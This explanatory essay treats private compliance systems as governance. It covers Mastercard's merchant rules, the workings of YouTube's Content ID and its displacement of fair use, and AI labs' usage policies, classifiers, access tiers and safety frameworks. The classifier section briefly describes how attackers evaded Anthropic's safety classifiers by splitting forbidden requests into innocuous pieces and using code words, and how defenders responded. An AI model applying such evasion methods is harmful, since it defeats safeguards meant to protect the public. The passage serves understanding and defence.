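# Private Compliance Systems as Working AI Governance, and What Content ID Shows About Them

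## What private compliance systems are and how to judge them

A private compliance system is a set of rules, detection tools, penalties and appeals that a company or industry body runs, and that people must obey in practice whatever the law says. Card networks, app stores and social media sites all run them. The best known in copyright is YouTube's Content ID, which checks uploaded videos against files that approved rightsholders supply and applies the action each rightsholder chose when it finds a match. The companies that build the most capable AI models (often called labs or frontier developers) now run similar systems to govern what people may do with those models. Researchers and lawmakers disagree about how far governments should rely on these systems to contain the risks of AI. Content ID is a useful test case because it has governed everyday conduct on a huge scale for well over a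 decade.

### The five parts

A private compliance system has a rule, a way to detect breaches, a way to decide cases, a penalty and an appeal. Card payment systems have all five. A shop that takes cards signs a contract with a bank, called its acquirer, which answers to the card network.

The network sets the rule, and a shop can break it without breaking any law. Mastercard's rulebook (2025) bars any transaction that is illegal or that might, "in the sole discretion of the Corporation", harm the company's goodwill or reflect badly on its brand. The ban covers "patently offensive" goods without serious artistic value, and any other material that Mastercard deems unacceptable to sell under its name.

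Detection depends partly on outsiders. Mastercard finds some cases itself, but under its *Security Rules and Procedures* (2025), a case can also start with a referral from the police, a government agency, an intellectual property owner or an industry group, or with a complaint from a bank or cardholder.

Mastercard then investigates, and if it finds a violation, it writes to the bank. The bank has five business days to answer, or two if a government body started the case or Mastercard prefers the shorter deadline. The bank must send documents including a remediation plan, the shop's contract and up to a year of monthly transaction figures. Mastercard receives the shop's side through the bank and makes the final decision.

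The penalty falls on both bank and shop. Mastercard may charge the bank USD 200,000 for each offending merchant. It may instead charge USD 2,500 a day, but only if the bank can show by "clear and convincing evidence" that the practice began less than 80 days before the notice. Eighty days at that rate comes to USD 200,000, so the daily charge is a discount for banks that can prove a later start. The shop may be added to MATCH, a database of merchants whose banks have dropped them. A listing lasts five years, according to Redo's *How to get off the MATCH list* (2026), and Stripe's *Terminated merchant files* says it generally disqualifies a merchant from using Stripe, a large payment processor. Some listed merchants did nothing wrong, since the listing reasons in Paystand's *High-Risk Merchant Lists and MATCH* include insolvency and identity theft in which somebody else opened an account in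 the merchant's name. Mastercard's *MATCH Pro* documentation gives October 15, 2026 as the launch date for a risk score that banks can get when they look up a new merchant, which would add a prediction to the record of past terminations.

Mastercard's appeal process is narrow. A bank has 30 days to ask Mastercard's chief franchise officer to review a charge, and may have to pay USD 500 for the request. The officer may decline to act, and any recommendation the officer makes is final. A bank can still sue in certain New York courts. A listed shop has to take its case to the bank that listed it, which may be unable to help. Stripe, for example, cannot remove a shop from the list if it met the criteria for excessive chargebacks (payments that cardholders reversed), even if the shop has since fixed the problem.

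The bank pays the fine, while the shop bears most of the loss from a wrong decision. The bank will often find it cheaper to drop a doubtful shop than to defend it. A website that hosts other people's videos faces much the same choice.

### Why companies build them

Legislatures write general rules, and courts apply them one dispute at a time. This works tolerably for a few large disputes but badly for millions of small acts a day, each of which would cost more to litigate than it is worth. The United States has a cheaper forum for copyright disputes worth up to $30,000, the Copyright Claims Board, but a panel of experts still has to consider each case.

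Besides volume, a private system requires someone with a reason to build it, usually fear of liability. A copyright owner who wins in a US court can claim between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work without proving any loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). A website held liable for infringing 10,000 works would owe at least $7.5 million. Mastercard says its own program similarly exists to protect the network and its member banks against fraud, regulatory and legal risk.

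Finally, these systems need a choke point. A film studio cannot track down every person who uploads a clip, but it can find the site that hosts the clips, and the site can remove any of them in seconds. Similarly, a card network can cut off a shop, and an AI lab can cut off customers who reach its model only through the lab's own computers.

Private compliance systems differ in where their rules come from and who supervises them. In pure self-regulation, a company writes and enforces its own rules for its own reasons, as Mastercard does to protect its goodwill. In other systems, government shares the work. FINRA, which US brokers fund, writes and enforces rules for them under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. A company can also enforce public law. Mastercard does some of this too, since the clause that protects its goodwill also bans illegal sales.

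Systems also drift from one type toward another. The legal scholar Xiyin Tang argues in *Privatizing Copyright* that copyright has done this on the largest platforms. According to Tang, Google and Facebook now rarely use the procedure Congress wrote and rely instead on confidential licenses with big rightsholders, so users must follow terms they are not allowed to read. If Tang is right, a platform cannot defend its copyright rules simply by pointing out that Congress passed a copyright act.

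### The copyright safe harbor

Congress set out its procedure in section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which creates safe harbors, legal shields that protect online services from paying damages for their users' copyright infringement. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* calls the arrangement a "grand bargain" between the creative industries and internet companies. The U.S. Code's *Title 17* lists the conditions for a site that hosts users' material. A site that learns of infringement, or of facts that make it obvious, must act quickly. It must not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. It must also remove material when a rightsholder sends a proper notice, and have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers. It need not monitor what users upload, so a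 site that scans every video does more than the safe harbor requires.

Removal on request is called notice and takedown. The rightsholder identifies the work and the offending material, and states a good-faith belief that neither the owner nor the law permits the use. The site must then "expeditiously" take the material down and tell the user, without a judge reviewing the claim first. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* stresses that compliance is voluntary, but a site that ignores notices loses its legal protection. The sender swears under penalty of perjury only that they are authorized to act for the copyright owner. The claim of infringement requires only good faith, although anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation is liable for the damage it causes.

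A user who thinks the removal was a mistake can send a counter-notice. The site must then restore the material within 10 to 14 business days, unless the rightsholder tells it that they have sued. In principle this is a strong remedy, because the rightsholder must either go to court or let the material return. But a counter-notice is burdensome to send. The user must provide a name, address and telephone number, accept the jurisdiction of a federal court, and swear under penalty of perjury to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake. *Privatizing Copyright* cites research by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield, who found that users rarely send counter-notices.

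Many of the hard cases depend on fair use, the US rule that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission, typically for criticism, news reporting, teaching or research. A court weighs the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for it. No fixed number of seconds is automatically lawful. The same thirty seconds of a song may be lawful in a review and infringing in an advertisement, and software that only recognizes the song cannot distinguish the two uses. A federal appeals court held in *Lenz v. Universal Music* that rightsholders must consider fair use before they send a takedown notice. They seldom do, according to Tang, and platforms mostly comply with the notices they get.

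The threat behind this bargain has recently weakened. On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court threw out a $1 billion jury verdict against the internet provider Cox for continuing to serve customers whom rightsholders had repeatedly reported for piracy. According to the Congressional Research Service, a company is now liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, and knowing about the infringement is not enough. In *Supreme Court Scales Back Copyright Contributory Liability for Online Services* (2026), the law firm Goodwin interprets the ruling as also covering social media and content platforms, and quotes Justice Sotomayor's warning that it "consigns" the safe harbor "to obsolescence".

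That may go too far. The ruling did not change vicarious liability, a separate doctrine covering companies that profit directly from infringement they could have stopped. Cox had escaped vicarious liability in a lower court because its customers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online. That defense would probably be harder for a platform that sells advertising around individual videos. Another law firm, Perkins Coie, expects in *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* that most companies will keep following the safe harbor rules for the extra protection. Either way, the systems that platforms built under the older, stronger threat of liability are still running.

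### Two tests

The first test is legitimacy, meaning whether the people bound by a rule have good reason to accept the authority of whoever makes and applies it. Political scientists developed useful terms for this in debates about the European Union, another powerful rule-maker that many of its subjects feel they never chose. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from people's participation in making decisions, from output legitimacy, which comes from results that serve them. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which depends on how well the process between input and output works, how open and inclusive it is, and whether those who run it have to account for what they do.

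For a private compliance system this comes down to four questions:

- Who had a say in the rule?
- Is the process fair, and does the company explain its decisions?
- Can an outsider review them?
- Do the results serve the people affected?

Mastercard's system gets a mixed score. Mastercard publishes its rulebook, including deadlines and charges, unlike the secret licenses Tang describes. But shops have no say in the rule, and a standard of "sole discretion" leaves them little to argue against. They also have to depend on the banks, which can go to court. As for results, the rule blocks card payments for images of sexual abuse, which nearly everyone wants, but it can also cut off a seller of lawful goods whom the network finds embarrassing.

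Good marks on one question do not make up for bad marks on another. Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, argues that a sound process is indispensable but cannot replace participation or good results. A company that adds an appeals desk has improved its process, but its users still had no part in writing the rule. Judging a private system also means comparing it with the alternatives its users realistically have. A court is more legitimate than a card network by almost any measure, but that does little for a shopkeeper who cannot afford to sue.

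The second test is effectiveness, meaning what share of the harm the system stops and how much permitted conduct it restricts in the process. A system under-enforces when it misses a real breach (a false negative) and over-enforces when it acts against permitted conduct (a false positive). Both errors matter, and an accuracy figure means little until one knows how common breaches are. Suppose that a site receives a million uploads and that 1% of them, or 10,000, break the rule. A detector that catches 95% of the breaches and wrongly flags only 1% of the permitted uploads will flag 9,500 uploads that break the rule and 9,900 that don't, so more than half of its flags will be wrong. If 20% of the uploads broke the rule, about 4% of the same detector's flags would be wrong.

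Real systems are harder to score than this because nobody has a complete list of the breaches. Companies tend to count what they can see, such as removals and appeals. A low appeal rate might mean that the system seldom errs, but it might equally mean that people do not know how to appeal or are afraid to. Research on counter-notices gives some reason to suspect the second explanation. Harm can also move elsewhere. If a seller who loses card payments switches to another payment method, the card network has protected itself without stopping the sale.

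The right balance between the two errors depends on how much harm a miss does. If a detector misses a pirated song, the owner loses some money and can often recover it later. If an AI system helps someone make a biological weapon, nobody can undo the harm. A detector that stops 95% of attempts might satisfy a record company and still be far too weak to guard against biological weapons. People might reasonably accept more wrongful refusals from an AI system in order to stop more of those attempts.

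## How Content ID works and how it became the everyday copyright rule

### Why YouTube built it

YouTube opened in 2005, and users soon filled it with television clips and music they did not own. Record labels threatened to sue in 2006. Google bought the site that fall for $1.65 billion, so anyone with a claim against YouTube could now sue a much richer company. In March 2007 Viacom, the owner of MTV and Comedy Central, sued YouTube and Google for $1 billion. YouTube launched Content ID later that year.

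The case, *Viacom v. YouTube*, depended on how much YouTube knew. A site keeps its safe harbor only if it acts quickly once it learns of infringement. YouTube knew that its site hosted pirated clips, but in 2010 the trial judge held that it could lose its protection only if it knew of particular ones. A federal appeals court agreed in 2012 but revived the case, because a jury could have found that YouTube's employees did know of particular clips. The trial judge ruled for YouTube again in 2013, and the companies settled in 2014.

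Other rightsholders suing YouTube complained that it offered its Content ID matching tools only to chosen partners. The appeals court also held that YouTube could restrict access to these tools without losing the safe harbor, because it had no duty to search for infringement.

YouTube still spent more than $100 million on Content ID, according to Google (2018). Scanning also carries some legal risk, because a site that finds infringement must act on it. The legal scholar Henning Grosse Ruse-Khan (2020), in *Automated Copyright Enforcement Online*, writes that a platform might scan anyway to avoid lawsuits like those that shut down the file-sharing services Napster and Grokster, to look trustworthy to rightsholders, or to get ahead of stricter laws. He thinks the most important reason is money. When a rightsholder runs advertisements on a user's video, YouTube takes a share, which he puts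 at around 40% to 50%. Rightsholders had received more than $12 billion from Content ID by the end of 2024. If YouTube's share stayed in that range throughout, it kept roughly $8 billion to $12 billion, many times what the system cost to build.

Matthew Sag (2017), in *Internet Safe Harbors and the Transformation of Copyright Law*, calls arrangements like this "DMCA-plus" agreements, private deals in which a platform does more for rightsholders than the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) requires. Without a deal, rightsholders could keep suing, at great cost and with a fair chance of losing, and YouTube could insist that they report every clip one at a time. Content ID let the two sides avoid both the lawsuits and the clip-by-clip reports. The people who uploaded the videos were not party to the deal.

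### From reference file to claim

The process starts with a reference file, a copy of a song, film or broadcast that the rightsholder delivers to YouTube. The rightsholder also provides a title, the names of the artist and record label or their equivalents, a list of the countries where it owns the work, and an instruction about what to do with matches. According to YouTube's copyright report for late 2022, the company turns each file into a digital fingerprint, a compact summary that computers can compare much faster than whole videos. YouTube's library already held more than 80 million reference files in 2018.

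Content ID checks every new upload against these fingerprints and applies the rightsholder's instruction before the video goes public. It also searches older videos, starting with recent and popular ones, according to YouTube's partner guide. A video can therefore receive a claim years after it was uploaded, when someone registers a song that plays in it.

Copied recordings are easier to recognize than cover versions, because a copy contains the same sound as the original. People who want to evade detection flip the picture, change its proportions or alter the speed of the audio, but Content ID could catch all of these changes by 2018. A teenager covering a hit on a guitar produces none of the sounds on the original record and may play in another key and at another speed, so the software has to recognize the tune.

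Google researchers described one way to do this in *The Intervalgram*. Their method measures how strongly each note of the scale sounds in a short stretch of music, then shifts the result to a common reference pitch so that a song looks much the same in C or in E. It repeats this for many overlapping stretches and searches a database of songs for the same progression using dynamic programming, a standard technique for lining up two sequences. A 2014 patent by Google employees describes a system that looks for a matching recording first and tries the melody only if it finds none.

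YouTube needs both kinds of match because a recorded song usually carries two copyrights, one in the composition and one in the recording, and different companies often own them. According to YouTube's *Content ID for music partners*, labels register recordings and publishers register compositions. If their instructions conflict, the most restrictive one applies, so a publisher can block a fan's video even if the label wants to earn money from it.

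The rightsholder can monetize the video by running advertisements on it, track it by collecting viewing statistics, or block it. It can choose differently for each country, so the same video may carry advertisements in France and be blocked in Japan.

Rightsholders can vary these instructions by how much of their work appears in a video or what percentage of the video it makes up. For example, a studio could ignore clips shorter than 20 seconds and block anything longer. Fair use has no such threshold, and an uploader has no obvious way to find out what threshold a rightsholder has set.

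Sag thinks software could do somewhat better than just measuring how much footage was copied. Fifteen minutes of a film shown in the original order are probably just an abridged copy. If the uploader has rearranged the same footage and broken it up with other material, the video is more likely to be a review, and software could send it to a person to check. Sag also cites a warning from the scholars Maayan Perel and Niva Elkin-Koren that translating a legal doctrine into numerical thresholds can unintentionally change the doctrine. He replies that the realistic alternative is "a bored and overworked paralegal following a checklist". That is a fair point about takedown notices, which somebody has to send. It is less reassuring about Content ID, which, according to Google, made 98% of its claims in 2017 without any action by the rightsholder.

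Content ID cannot determine who owns a work, so it relies on what rightsholders declare. YouTube's *Content eligible for Content ID* requires them to hold exclusive rights in every country where they claim ownership, and rules out public domain recordings, karaoke tracks, sound effects and most video game footage as references. Partners sometimes break these rules by accident. One news channel registered a broadcast containing public domain footage of a Mars rover from NASA, the US space agency. Content ID then made claims against other news channels that had used the footage, and against NASA's own channel. The matches were correct, but the news channel that registered the broadcast did not own the footage.

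### Who may use it

YouTube says it restricts access to Content ID mainly because a bad reference file can affect thousands of videos, while a bad takedown notice usually affects one or a handful. It therefore offers three tools of increasing power.

Anyone can use a web form to ask YouTube to remove a video. The Copyright Match Tool searches for copies automatically, but the user decides what to do about each one. It is open to people who have already made a valid removal request and to members of the YouTube Partner Program, which shares advertising revenue with creators. More than 3 million channels had access to it by the end of 2023, according to Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*.

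Only Content ID lets rightsholders automatically claim videos and collect the money those videos earn. To qualify, an applicant must own exclusive rights to a substantial body of original material that people often upload to YouTube. Someone with one widely copied film would probably not qualify, although copyright law protects that film as fully as it protects Disney's. Smaller rightsholders can use Content ID through companies that manage claims for them. YouTube also lets some experienced partners manually claim videos the software missed, provided they mark exactly where their material appears.

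As a result, copyright enforcement on YouTube is very concentrated. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports, from YouTube's own figures, that 7,626 rightsholders had access to Content ID that year and 4,454 used it. They made 2,502,941,368 claims, or about 79 every second, which was 14% more than in 2024 even though slightly fewer rightsholders took part. Another 295,531 rightsholders used the web form and 173,338 used the Copyright Match Tool. The 4,454 active Content ID users still accounted for 99.48% of all copyright actions on the site, and they chose to monetize more than 90% of their claims.

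### One video's route through the system

Suppose Ana, a music critic in Ohio, uploads a 12-minute review of a new album. She plays 25 seconds of one song to criticize it, which is a good candidate for fair use. She belongs to the Partner Program, and her video earns $40 a day in its first week and $5 a day after that. The label that owns the recording has set Content ID to monetize every match.

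Content ID finds the song and attaches a claim, and the video goes online with advertisements. YouTube emails Ana. The claim does not count against her channel, and the easiest response is to ignore it. YouTube's *Learn about copyright claims* also suggests muting the song, replacing it or cutting the segment out. Any of these would remove the claim, but also the evidence for her criticism. In some cases a creator can share the revenue with a music publisher. She can also dispute the claim.

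Ana's first deadline comes five days after the claim. Under the rules in YouTube's *Monetization during Content ID disputes*, YouTube holds the video's revenue for those five days, then releases it to the label if she has done nothing. If she disputes within the five days, YouTube holds everything from the day of the claim until the dispute ends. If she waits until the eighth day, YouTube holds only what comes in from then on, so the label keeps the first week's $280 and Ana can contest only the $5 a day that follows. This is still better for her than the old system. Until YouTube changed its policy after an announcement in 2016, a disputed video earned nothing for anyone, which YouTube acknowledged was especially frustrating when a wrong claim came in a video's first few days.

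The dispute goes to the label, which has 30 days to release the claim, reject the dispute or go straight to a legal removal request. If it does nothing, the claim expires. YouTube's *Dispute a copyright claim* justifies letting the claimant judge its own claim by saying that YouTube does not know who has licensed what and cannot determine what counts as fair use. Both statements are true of any website, but under this arrangement the first person to consider Ana's defense works for the label that is collecting her revenue.

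If the label rejects the dispute, Ana can appeal, though she may first have to verify her identity. If she appeals within five days, YouTube again keeps holding the money. Otherwise, it pays the label what it has held so far. According to YouTube's *Appeal a Content ID claim*, the label has seven days to answer the appeal. The period used to be 30 days, and Tubefilter (2022) reported that YouTube cut it after creators complained that the process took too long.

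The label also judges the appeal, but this time it cannot insist on its claim and keep the advertisements running. It has to either release the claim or file a legal removal request, which is YouTube's name for a takedown notice. The music company AWAL tells its artists in *What to Do When You Receive a Message* that they can go on monetizing an appealed video only if the uploader cancels the appeal. A label that mainly wants the revenue therefore has good reason to release the claim, since it will lose that revenue either way.

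Ana is taking a bigger risk, because if the label files a valid removal request, YouTube takes the video down and her channel gets a copyright strike. The label can schedule the request with a seven-day delay, which gives her a last chance to act. A strike expires after 90 days, and first offenders have to pass a short course called Copyright School. According to YouTube's *Copyright strike basics*, a creator with three strikes may lose the account, all its videos and the right to open another account. Members of the Partner Program get seven extra days to resolve the matter. Someone who lives off a channel might sensibly let the label keep the income from one video, even if the fair use argument is strong.

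If Ana persists, she sends a counter-notice with the personal details and oath the law requires. If it is complete and clearly explains her right to use the song, YouTube forwards it to the label, including her name and address. Creators who worry about privacy can have a lawyer submit it for them. The label then has ten US business days to produce evidence of legal action. Under YouTube's *Respond to a counter notification*, a lawsuit that asks only for damages is not enough, so the label has to seek an order against the infringement itself. Because Ana lives in the United States, the label could instead bring a case before the Copyright Claims Board. The video stays down while the case is pending. If the label does nothing, the video returns. AWAL warns its artists that they cannot then claim it again.

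The label's three response periods total about seven weeks. If Ana wins, she collects the held revenue, but nobody compensates her for the weeks the video was offline.

A claim that blocks the video does more harm from the start, because the video has no viewers and runs no advertisements. Ana can then skip the dispute and appeal directly, and the label must answer within seven days. She gets a faster decision but risks a strike sooner. If her video were vertical and between one and three minutes long, any active claim would block it, even if the label had asked only to monetize or track it. That rule comes from YouTube's format for short videos and has no counterpart in copyright law.

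### How the system displaced the rule

Few disagreements get as far as Ana's. Uploaders disputed 0.51% of the claims made in 2025 and won about two-thirds of those disputes. Only 10,698 claims reached the stage at which the rightsholder had to sue or let the video stand, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit. At most, then, there were 106 lawsuits from 2.5 billion claims, or fewer than one for every 23 million. Some of the other claims were surely correct, and nobody had reason to contest them. But courts can apply fair use only to the very few claims that reach them.

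Challenging a takedown in court takes unusual resources. In 2010 Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor and a leading critic of copyright law, posted a 49-minute lecture on YouTube that included five clips of people around the world dancing to the same song, the longest of them 47 seconds. In 2013 a record company, Liberation Music, had the lecture taken down with a legal notice. Lessig sent a counter-notice but withdrew it when the company threatened to sue. He then sued the company, with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and a large law firm working for free. The company settled, paid damages and agreed that he had made fair use of the song. Sag tells the story to show how rare such cases are. An ordinary uploader does not know copyright law as Lessig does and cannot find lawyers so easily.

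Sag compares copyright law as written with its "functional balance", meaning what people can publish in practice. The two have never matched exactly. Documentary makers had a right to quote old films long before insurers and broadcasters would let them rely on it. But offline, practice still followed the law. After the Supreme Court ruled in 1994 that a commercial parody could be fair use, television networks grew bolder about using other people's footage in comedy programs because their lawyers had read the decision. Sag argues that the law has much less influence on practice online. Nobody at YouTube considers whether a karaoke video is lawful before it appears, and the site is just as unlikely to check whether a complaint is sound. In 2008 it took down several of John McCain's presidential campaign advertisements over brief news clips, and the campaign had to wait out the ten-day statutory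 delay during the election.

Content ID is tied even less closely to fair use law than takedown notices are. YouTube's *Submit a copyright removal request* reminds rightsholders to consider fair use before they send a takedown notice. A Content ID claim is not a takedown notice, and it is doubtful whether the legal duty to consider fair use applies to it. The rightsholder sets a policy once, and the software applies it to everything that matches. If the Supreme Court widened fair use, Content ID would keep making the same claims until rightsholders changed their policies.

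Content ID is more generous than the law in one respect. A couple who set their wedding video to a hit song have probably infringed two copyrights, and under notice and takedown the video would be removed. Under Content ID it usually stays up with advertisements on it. Google's favorite example is a video of a marriage proposal filmed to a song by the Australian singer Betty Who. The video has had more than 14 million views and brought the song new attention. Cover artists also benefit, since YouTube lets them share the revenue from some songs they had no license to perform.

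Ana gets much less from the arrangement. Copyright law would let her play her 25 seconds in the review for free, while the couple would need permission for their wedding video. Content ID finds a match in both videos and takes the advertising revenue from both. For people who infringe, this is a cheap license that they could never have negotiated. People whose use is lawful have to pay for something the law gives them free, unless they are willing to go through the dispute process. Grosse Ruse-Khan concludes that users lose out when others exploit their videos in this way, and he questions whether anything in copyright law supports taking the revenue from a lawful use. Sag is more reluctant to total up the gains and losses, because he thinks there is no common measure for the speech that the looser system makes possible and the speech that it suppresses.

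Grosse Ruse-Khan also argues that a rule changes its nature when a platform builds it into software. Ordinary law exists because people recognize it and act on it. A driver can break a speed limit and argue about it afterward in court. If a device in the engine prevents speeding, the driver has nothing to argue about and experiences the limit as a fact about the car. Content ID works more like the device, since it blocks the video or places the advertisement before anyone has heard the uploader's side. The comparison is imperfect because Ana can contest the claim and may win, but the decision has already taken effect by then. Under the safe harbor alone, her video would have stayed up and earned her money until the label sent a notice.

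Other platforms have adopted much of the design. By 2020 Facebook and Instagram were also matching uploads against rightsholders' files and letting rightsholders earn money from the matches. TikTok at first offered no such tool and tried to license all the music its users might want, but it has since built its own matching system. A creator who leaves YouTube because of its rules will find much the same rules on other large video sites.

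## The systems AI labs and platforms run today

YouTube can compare an upload with a file that a rightsholder has supplied. AI labs have a harder job because nobody can supply a copy of every dangerous question a person might ask. They have to write rules about kinds of conduct and train software to recognize that conduct. They also decide which customers get their strongest models and when a new model is safe to release. So far, the US government has mostly used voluntary requests to try to influence these decisions.

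### Usage policies, classifiers and bans

The basic rules are in a usage policy, which customers accept when they open an account. Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid using their models for weapons of mass destruction, malicious hacking, fraud and sexual material involving children. Most of this is already illegal, but the policies also forbid some lawful uses. For example, Anthropic's 2025 usage policy bars sexually explicit writing, which a novelist may lawfully publish.

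These policies apply to powerful customers too. In early 2026 the US Defense Department insisted on being allowed to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

Labs detect most breaches with classifiers, smaller AI models that score what users type and what the main model writes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic built one kind. The researchers start with a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. A language model writes many sample questions and answers of both kinds, translates them into other languages and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a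 model's safeguards). The researchers then train one classifier on the questions and another on the answers. The second scores each answer as the main model writes it and can cut it off.

Attackers got around this by splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, or by having the model use code words for dangerous chemicals, so that the answer looked innocent by itself. In response, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) introduced a classifier that scores each answer together with its question. To save computing power, a lightweight check screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier.

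The written list serves the same purpose as YouTube's reference files, but the lab writes it itself, and it requires harder judgments. Suppose Dana, who runs computer security at a small hospital, asks a model for code that exploits a flaw in the hospital's software so she can convince her managers that the flaw is serious. A criminal planning to attack the hospital would ask for the same code, and the classifier has little besides the text to distinguish them. Wherever the lab sets the threshold, it will refuse some people like Dana or help some criminals, and probably both.

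The mildest penalty is a refusal. A lab can also pass the request to a less capable model, as Anthropic did with some requests when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If an account keeps setting off the classifiers, the lab may investigate and close it. An individual whose account is closed usually just loses access to a chatbot, but a startup that has built its product on the model could lose its business.

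Banned users can ask the lab to reconsider, and the lab decides. Users usually can't formally appeal a single refusal. They can reword the question or try another company's model, but nobody has to answer them by a deadline or give reasons. They also may not know whose rule stopped them, since many people use these models through another company's app, which can add its own restrictions. A YouTube uploader learns who made the claim and can eventually force the claimant to either release it or send a legal notice.

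### Access tiers

Dana might get a better result by showing who she is. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has different safeguards, so the same request can get different answers depending on who sends it.

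This arrangement also has the five parts of a private compliance system. Anthropic sets the eligibility rule, applicants must provide evidence that they meet it, and Anthropic decides whether they do. The penalty for failing is staying on the restricted version, and rejected applicants have no legal right to an outside review.

Anthropic restricts access to Mythos because a skilled attacker could do great damage with it, and YouTube restricts access to Content ID to limit the harm from bad reference files. Both reasons are sound, but both rules favor established organizations. A large security company has the staff to handle an application and a track record to support it. Dana's hospital may have neither, although it has just as much need to find its security flaws.

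Even governments have had to negotiate for access. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the first Mythos model only to selected organizations, so they could secure their own software. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that the European Commission confirmed on June 1 that it had reached an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos. The Commission oversees general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, so it was negotiating with a company it regulates.

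### Safety frameworks

Usage policies and access tiers restrict customers. A lab can also restrict itself with a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what safeguards they trigger. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework sets conditions for developing and releasing models based on their capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could make existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, and the "Critical" threshold if it could open up new ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and must also have them during development if the model is Critical.

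Detection here means testing the model before release. An internal safety group reviews the results and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. The penalty is a delayed or canceled release, which the company imposes on itself.

Labs sometimes hold a model back. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on September 28, 2026 over safety concerns. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model". Outsiders can see a halt like this, but they are much less likely to learn that a lab narrowly decided to go ahead.

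Nobody outside the company can appeal a release decision, including the people a bad release would put at risk, many of whom will never have used the model. The lab can also change the rule. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so one lab's carelessness could lead another to loosen its standard. California now requires large developers to publish their frameworks, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how the state applies this law will have effects around the world.

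### Likeness detection

Since 2024, YouTube has required uploaders to disclose realistic footage they made or altered with AI, so that the company can label the video. People who intend to deceive viewers have little reason to comply. YouTube also adapted the design of Content ID to find imitations of real people.

In October 2025, YouTube began opening a tool called likeness detection to members of its Partner Program. A creator enrolls with a government ID and a short video of their face, which together replace the reference file used in Content ID. YouTube searches new uploads for that face and shows the creator a list of likely matches. The creator can then ask YouTube to remove a video.

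When YouTube reviews a complaint under its privacy guidelines, it considers whether AI produced or altered the footage, whether the footage looks real, whether the uploader disclosed the use of AI, and whether the video is parody or otherwise has public value. The uploader normally has 48 hours to respond before the review.

This improves on Content ID in two respects. The identity check gives some assurance that the face belongs to the person enrolling, while Content ID relies on rightsholders' declarations of ownership. YouTube also considers parody before it imposes a penalty. A comedian with an AI sketch about a film star is therefore in a better position than Ana, whose review received a claim before anyone considered fair use.

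A face match does not show that a video is fake, and YouTube warned creators at launch that the results might include genuine clips of them. A politician searching for deepfakes may find a real and embarrassing interview. If the politician asks YouTube to remove it, somebody there has to recognize that it is real. Content ID likewise can match a copyrighted clip but cannot determine whether its use is fair.

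The first version of YouTube's likeness detection tool did not search for imitated voices. Its main remedy was removal, with no option to take a video's advertising revenue instead. Because the complaint is about privacy, an uploader who loses cannot send a copyright counter-notice, which would force the person who complained to either sue or let the video return. People who want protection also have to give YouTube a scan of their face.

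The legal background also differs. Congress wrote the copyright rules that Content ID displaced, but in the United States the right to control one's likeness comes mainly from state law and varies by state. YouTube gives a creator in a state with weak protection much the same remedy as one in California. Few people would object to a private system filling this gap in the law.

### The June 2026 order on access before release

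President Trump revoked a Biden-era testing requirement for advanced models on his first day back in office in January 2025. On June 2, 2026, he signed an executive order that restored a voluntary version of it. Newsday reports that he had called off a signing event in May because he disliked the text, and that he told reporters he wanted nothing to get in the way of the country's lead over China.

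Under the order, developers can give the government a model to test up to 30 days before its wider release. The National Security Agency decides which models are advanced enough to be covered. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* explains that the early review should leave time to fix any flaws. The government has no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), so the lab still decides whether to release the model.

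In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) advise clients of the law firm Skadden that the order could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, believes this has already happened. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), it calls the framework for carrying out the order "voluntary" in name only.

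Events that summer give this view some support. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* reports that the US government intervened twice to restrict or delay access to new models, first with Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A lab that has seen officials hold up a rival's product has a strong reason to cooperate, even where the order lets it refuse.

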